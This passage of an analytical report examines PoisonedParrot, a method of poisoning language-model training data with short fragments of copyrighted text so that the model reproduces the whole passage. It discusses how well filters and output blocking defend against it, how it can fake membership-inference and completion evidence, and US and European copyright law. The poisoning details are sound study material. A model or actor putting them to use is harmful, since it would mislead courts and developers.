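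Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using three published poisoning attacks. The poisoned samples passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean versions. Formatting affected the pass rate much more. For one kind of junk page, removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%.

Having a language model rewrite web text before training on it is more promising. Graf and colleagues found that this removed poisons made of unnatural strings but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting might damage PoisonedParrot more than it damages false claims, because PoisonedParrot depends on exact wording and a claim can survive rewording. Seven-word fragments would be unlikely to survive, though a short one such as "not just the" might. Graf and colleagues did not test poisons of this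 kind.

They also suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. That would make poisoning through comments harder but would not stop an attacker who publishes poisons on their own websites.

Later training on clean data might also weaken the effect. In Graf's experiments, poisons making up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for one brand over another by 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced that increase to 2.6 points. But Bouaziz's planted secrets survived clean training, and it is unclear whether a memorised passage would fade like the brand preference or persist like the secrets.

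### Blocking protected text at output

A developer can also check what a model writes before users see it. Hans and colleagues mention a method by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues that uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether a string belongs to a large set, but warn that it can miss near-duplicates. PoisonedParrot poses a more basic problem for a filter built from the training data, because the full target was never in that data.

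A filter built from a library of protected works would avoid this, since it doesn't matter how the model came to produce the text. But the filter needs a minimum match length. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that researchers commonly use 50 tokens. PoisonedParrot's entire target, including the words in the prompt, is only about 43 tokens long, so a filter with a 50-token minimum would miss even a perfect copy.

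The filter would also have to tolerate small errors, which a poisoned model may well make. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes passages that a model had clearly memorised but reproduced with more than the five edits allowed, because of punctuation and formatting. *Extracting books from production language models* deals with this by joining matching blocks separated by small gaps. An output filter could do the same with a lower length threshold, but it would block more legitimate quotations and stock phrases. An output filter also wouldn't protect open-weight models, which people can run without it.

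## Judging a claim of copying when the training data may be poisoned

Copyright holders who suspect a developer of using their work usually can't see the training data until a court orders the developer to show it, so before then their evidence has to come from the model. They can use membership inference, which relies on the model's output probabilities, or a completion test, which checks whether the model can continue a text from its opening words. PoisonedParrot can produce false evidence of both kinds.

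### Membership inference

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried four membership inference methods on their fine-tuned Llama-7B models. Each method scores a text and counts it as training data if the score passes a threshold. The simplest uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, which is usually lower for text the model was trained on. Lowercase compares the text's perplexity with that of a lower-case version, and Zlib compares it with the text's compressed size. Min-K% Prob uses only the least likely tokens.

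For each method, the authors set the threshold so that the target just counted as unseen, then measured what share of the real training samples the method still detected. A high share means that the method rates most training samples as more likely than the target to have been in the training data.

| Method | Clean model | c = 3 | c = 5 | c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 84.1% | 35.1% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
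| Lowercase | 90.1% | 61.1% | 27.1% | 9.1% |
| Zlib | 86.2% | 38.7% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Min-K% Prob | 71.5% | 30.3% | 13.9% | 4.2% |

With seven-word windows, only 1.6% of the real training samples had lower perplexity than the target, which the model was never trained on in full. Any perplexity threshold that identified more than 1.6% of those samples would also flag the target as training data.

The model was trained on each ordinary sample once and on each fragment of the target about 30 times, so it is no surprise that the target scores as more familiar. The paper doesn't report these scores for models trained on exact copies, which would have been a fairer comparison. But a claimant would have no reason to mention either point, and a score of this kind could look very convincing in court.

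Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership inference is weak evidence even without poisoning. To interpret a result, a claimant needs the false positive rate, which is the chance that a model would get such a score without training on the text. Measuring this rate requires retraining the model without the text. An outsider doesn't have the training data, and retraining a large model would be prohibitively expensive anyway.

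Claimants therefore use substitutes, and Zhang, Das and colleagues criticize each. One is to compare the text with others published after the model's training ended, but newer texts mention newer events, so a model may predict the older text better even if it never trained on it. Another is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but once a text is published, other pages repeat its details. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and none of the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in a passage from the books, because so many other pages mention him. Poisoning exploits the same weakness deliberately, by putting the target's words in other texts.

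Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the methods they tested often mistook data that merely resembled a training sample for training data. They imagine an auditor presenting such a result to a judge or jury, and the accused developer discrediting it by showing how often the method errs on similar data.

One remedy is for a publisher, such as a news site, to add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. A model that hasn't trained on an article's number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking it among the 1,000 most likely of the billion possibilities. In general, the false positive rate is at most k/N for a true number among the top k of N. But Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that this works only if publishing the number doesn't affect any other training data. A dishonest publisher could copy the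 number onto other websites, so the remedy protects developers from chance matches but does little against fraud.

### Completion tests

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept long verbatim completions as proof. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. A long, unpredictable passage has an enormous number of plausible alternatives, so a model should almost never produce it by luck. This is why the usual minimum length is 50 tokens.

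PoisonedParrot's completions are about 32 tokens long, which is probably below that minimum, but an exact match by coincidence is already very unlikely at this length. If each position had only four plausible tokens, all equally likely, there would be 4³², or about 18 billion billion, possible continuations, and 10,000 attempts would have less than one chance in a million billion of including the right one. A near copy is more likely to occur by chance, but a full sentence with a word or two wrong would still be very hard to explain that way.

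Requiring a long match makes coincidence unlikely but doesn't rule out poisoning. The estimate for coincidence assumes that a model not trained on the passage isn't especially likely to produce it, and poisons can make it more likely. Liu and colleagues make the general point that completing a text doesn't show that a model trained on it, and that someone has to inspect the training data to establish that. A length requirement still helps in practice, because poisoning with fragments seems to work much less well on long passages.

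Experts can also measure how easily a passage comes out. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they don't need to sample thousands of completions. The probability of an exact completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = Π p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives each token of a passage a probability of 0.9, it produces a 32-token passage about once in 29 attempts and a 50-token one about once in 200. Probabilistic extraction measures this chance. Lemley, Cooper and colleagues used it on 13 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* and recovered substantial parts of at least some books. Near-verbatim extraction also counts completions with a few small errors. PoisonedParrot reports neither the verbatim nor the near-verbatim probability for its models, though both would be more informative than the best of 10,000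 completions.

The amount of copied text is the best quick clue to whether poisoning is a plausible excuse. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Stanford researchers got Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book. The longest unbroken passage they extracted from any of the four systems they tested was 9,070 words. Covering that passage with seven-word fragments, each repeated 30 times, would take about 270,000 poisons, and there is no evidence that a model would join fragments into a passage that long. A developer's claim that PoisonedParrot caused such output would therefore not be credible.

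Shorter outputs are harder to judge. According to Rijo, OpenAI's expert in the *New York Times* case found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the longest passages the two sides' experts found in the logs were 29 and 43 words. PoisonedParrot's target is about that long. Other websites often quote and republish news articles, which is a much likelier explanation than poisoning, but the length alone doesn't rule poisoning out.

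### Copying in US law

To win a US copyright case, a claimant must own a valid copyright and prove that the defendant copied original parts of the work, as the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). Defendants rarely admit to copying, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the work and the similarity between the two works. Someone who independently writes the same words has not infringed.

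Independent creation is probably a weak defense for a developer whose training data was poisoned, even if the developer never had the original passage. The output matches the passage because the poisons quote it, and copying from a copy still counts as copying. A better argument is that training on the poisons copied nothing protected, because each poison takes only three to seven words in a row and US copyright doesn't cover short phrases. A claimant could reply that the fragments together make up the whole passage.

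The output may also be too short to support a claim of copying. Twenty-four words are a tiny part of a novel, though courts also consider how important the words are. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), a magazine lost for copying roughly 300 words from Gerald Ford's memoirs, partly because they were the heart of the book. A troll would have a stronger claim with a poem or a song lyric, where 32 words can be a large share of the work.

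An innocent infringer is still liable, as when a publisher prints a plagiarised book in good faith, but innocence can reduce the damages. The Copyright Act normally allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, but a court can award as little as $200 if the defendant had no reason to suspect infringement. Defendants generally lose this reduction if they had access to a published copy with a copyright notice. A developer who had only the fragments could argue that it never had such access, at least until someone told it what the model was producing.

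### Whether the model is itself a copy

Copyright claims can concern the copies a developer makes for training, the model's outputs, or the model itself. If a model reproduces a work because of poisoning, the claim that the developer trained on that work is false, but claims about the outputs or the model itself could still succeed.

In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that US courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if it is "straightforward to extract" the work. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. (Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) Because this test depends on how easily the text can be extracted, a poisoned model could contain a copy of a text that its developer never had.

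An accuser who supplies the first eight words and keeps the best of 10,000 attempts has not shown that extraction is easy. Sag (2026) argues similarly in his OpenAI litigation brief, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, that courts should judge outputs "under realistic conditions" when deciding whether training was fair use.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say in *The Files Are in the Computer* that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of "that specific piece of training data" (Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quotes the definition in full). By that standard, a poisoned model that produces the target text has not memorised it, because the text was never training data.

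*How courts should treat AI models memorization of some content* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) proposes requiring claimants to prove that a model memorised a specific work by showing an infringing output. This would weed out many speculative claims, but someone who had poisoned the training data would also have such an output.

### Where the cases stand

The *New York Times* case is now part of a group of lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In 2025 he refused to dismiss claims that OpenAI's outputs were substantially similar to the newspapers' articles. In September 2026 both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The main question is whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the judge accepted 56 briefs from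 outsiders on November 6. The US government is among those backing fair use, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation". That accusation is about how the Times questioned the model, not about planted training data. OpenAI also says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' own domains, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Even a perfect blocklist of that kind would let through quotations and copies on other sites, so a model could learn an article's wording without an attacker and without any data from the newspaper's website.

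European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. An English court found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not contain copies of Getty Images' photographs. Lemley and Cooper note that US courts have not yet faced the question. The appeal in the ChatGPT case was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the same Munich court largely sided with GEMA against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, reports that the Suno ruling wasn't final either.

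In the Suno case, the company admitted to using one of the six disputed songs, "Forever Young", during development, so nobody needs to infer from the output whether Suno had access to that song.

### Who planted the fragments

Existing rules give some idea of how a US court might treat poisoned training data, but what follows is an inference from them.

If a stranger planted the fragments, the copyright holder may be accusing the developer in good faith. The claim that the developer trained on the passage would be false, but the model would still produce the passage. The developer might then owe reduced damages for the output, or none if the amount was trivial or the use was fair. It could also argue that it didn't make the copy, because an attacker prepared the text and a user prompted for it, and US courts generally require some deliberate act by the person they hold directly liable. The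 developer would still be wise to block the passage once it learned of the problem.

A claimant who planted the fragments has a much weaker case. *Field v. Google* (2006) is a close precedent. Blake Field, a lawyer, posted 51 of his writings online, knowing that Google would keep copies in its cache and that he could have prevented this with a line of code, then sued over the copies. The court found that he had set out to manufacture a claim and ruled for Google, partly because his conduct had given it an implied licence. A poisoner would find it hard to argue that they had agreed only to training on scattered fragments, and not to reproduction of the whole passage, because they planted the fragments to make the model reproduce it.

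The developer could also plead unclean hands, which lets a court refuse relief to a claimant whose own misconduct is directly connected to the claim. This defence fits the facts well, but it traditionally applies to injunctions and other equitable remedies, so it might not defeat a demand for damages. Copyright misuse fits less well. Courts have mostly applied it to owners who try to extend their rights beyond copyright, as in *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), where a software company's licences barred customers from developing competing products. A court might extend the doctrine to manufactured evidence.

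A claimant who poisoned the training data could even face prosecution. John Steele and Paul Hansmeier, the lawyers behind Prenda Law, uploaded pornographic films to file-sharing sites, sued people who downloaded them and collected about $6 million, mostly in settlements. They hid their role from the courts. Both pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud and money laundering, and in 2019 Hansmeier was sentenced to 14 years in prison and Steele to five. Many of the people they sued had actually downloaded the films. A poisoner who accused a developer of training on a passage would be alleging something that never happened, which seems worse.

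If the developer also trained on the real passage, it made a copy, and whether that was lawful depends on fair use or a licence, mostly regardless of the poisoning. Poisoning could still matter to a claim about the output, because the model might not have produced the passage without it. A claimant who planted the fragments might also be denied an injunction.

### When a developer blames poisoning

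Developers have an incentive to allege poisoning whenever a model outputs something embarrassing. The allegation is easy to make, and the developer holds most of the evidence, so a court should expect the developer to produce the poisoned samples. If PoisonedParrot's numbers are typical, there should be hundreds of them, with each fragment of the copyrighted work repeated in about 30 unrelated texts. A developer who can't find such a cluster, or who has deleted the data, has little basis for alleging poisoning.

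A court also should not simply trust the developer's records. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) found that a model's owner can construct a plausible training record that leaves out a disputed sample the model did train on. The experiments used small image classifiers, and doing the same for a large language model would be much harder. But a developer could use a simpler trick and add fake poisons to its files after someone sues. Independent copies of the data help with both problems. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, keeps dated snapshots of the web, so an expert can check whether a supposed poison was online before training began.

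### An order of checks

An expert could start with the cheapest checks and stop when the answer is clear.

1. Repeat the output. Turn off web search first, because a chatbot that looks up an article can quote it without having memorised anything. Record every prompt, the settings and the number of attempts, including failures. Run the same test on other passages from the same work, and on a model that can't have trained on it. If the model recites the whole book, poisoning is a poor explanation.
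2. Search the training data for the passage. Ignore capitals, punctuation and line breaks, and look for quotations and near copies as well as the original. If the passage is there, the developer trained on it, whatever else the data contains. The search has to cover every stage of training, since the passage may be missing from pretraining and present in a fine-tuning set.
3. Search for clusters of fragments. The expert knows the target, so this is much easier than what ParrotTrap has to do. Count how many documents contain each run of three to seven words, then do the same for comparable passages from the same work. What would be suspicious is a series of overlapping and otherwise rare phrases, each in dozens of texts about unrelated subjects.
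4. Trace the sources and dates. Fragments that appeared within a few weeks on a handful of new websites suggest a campaign, while quotations in years of reviews and discussions do not. Website registration records, account details and payments may show who was responsible, which determines whether the claimant can be blamed.
5. Retrain without the fragments, if that is affordable. If the output disappears, the fragments probably caused it.

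Retraining is realistic for fine-tuned models. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues completed all their experiments in about two weeks on a modest cluster. Retraining a large pretrained model is usually infeasible. An expert could instead fine-tune a small model on the suspected poisons, but that would only show that the poisons can make a model emit copyrighted text, not that they did so in the disputed model.

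The repeated runs by Liu and colleagues suggest that whether a model produces a particular passage depends partly on chance, so one retraining run isn't enough. The expert should train several models with the fragments and several without, then compare how often each group produces the passage.
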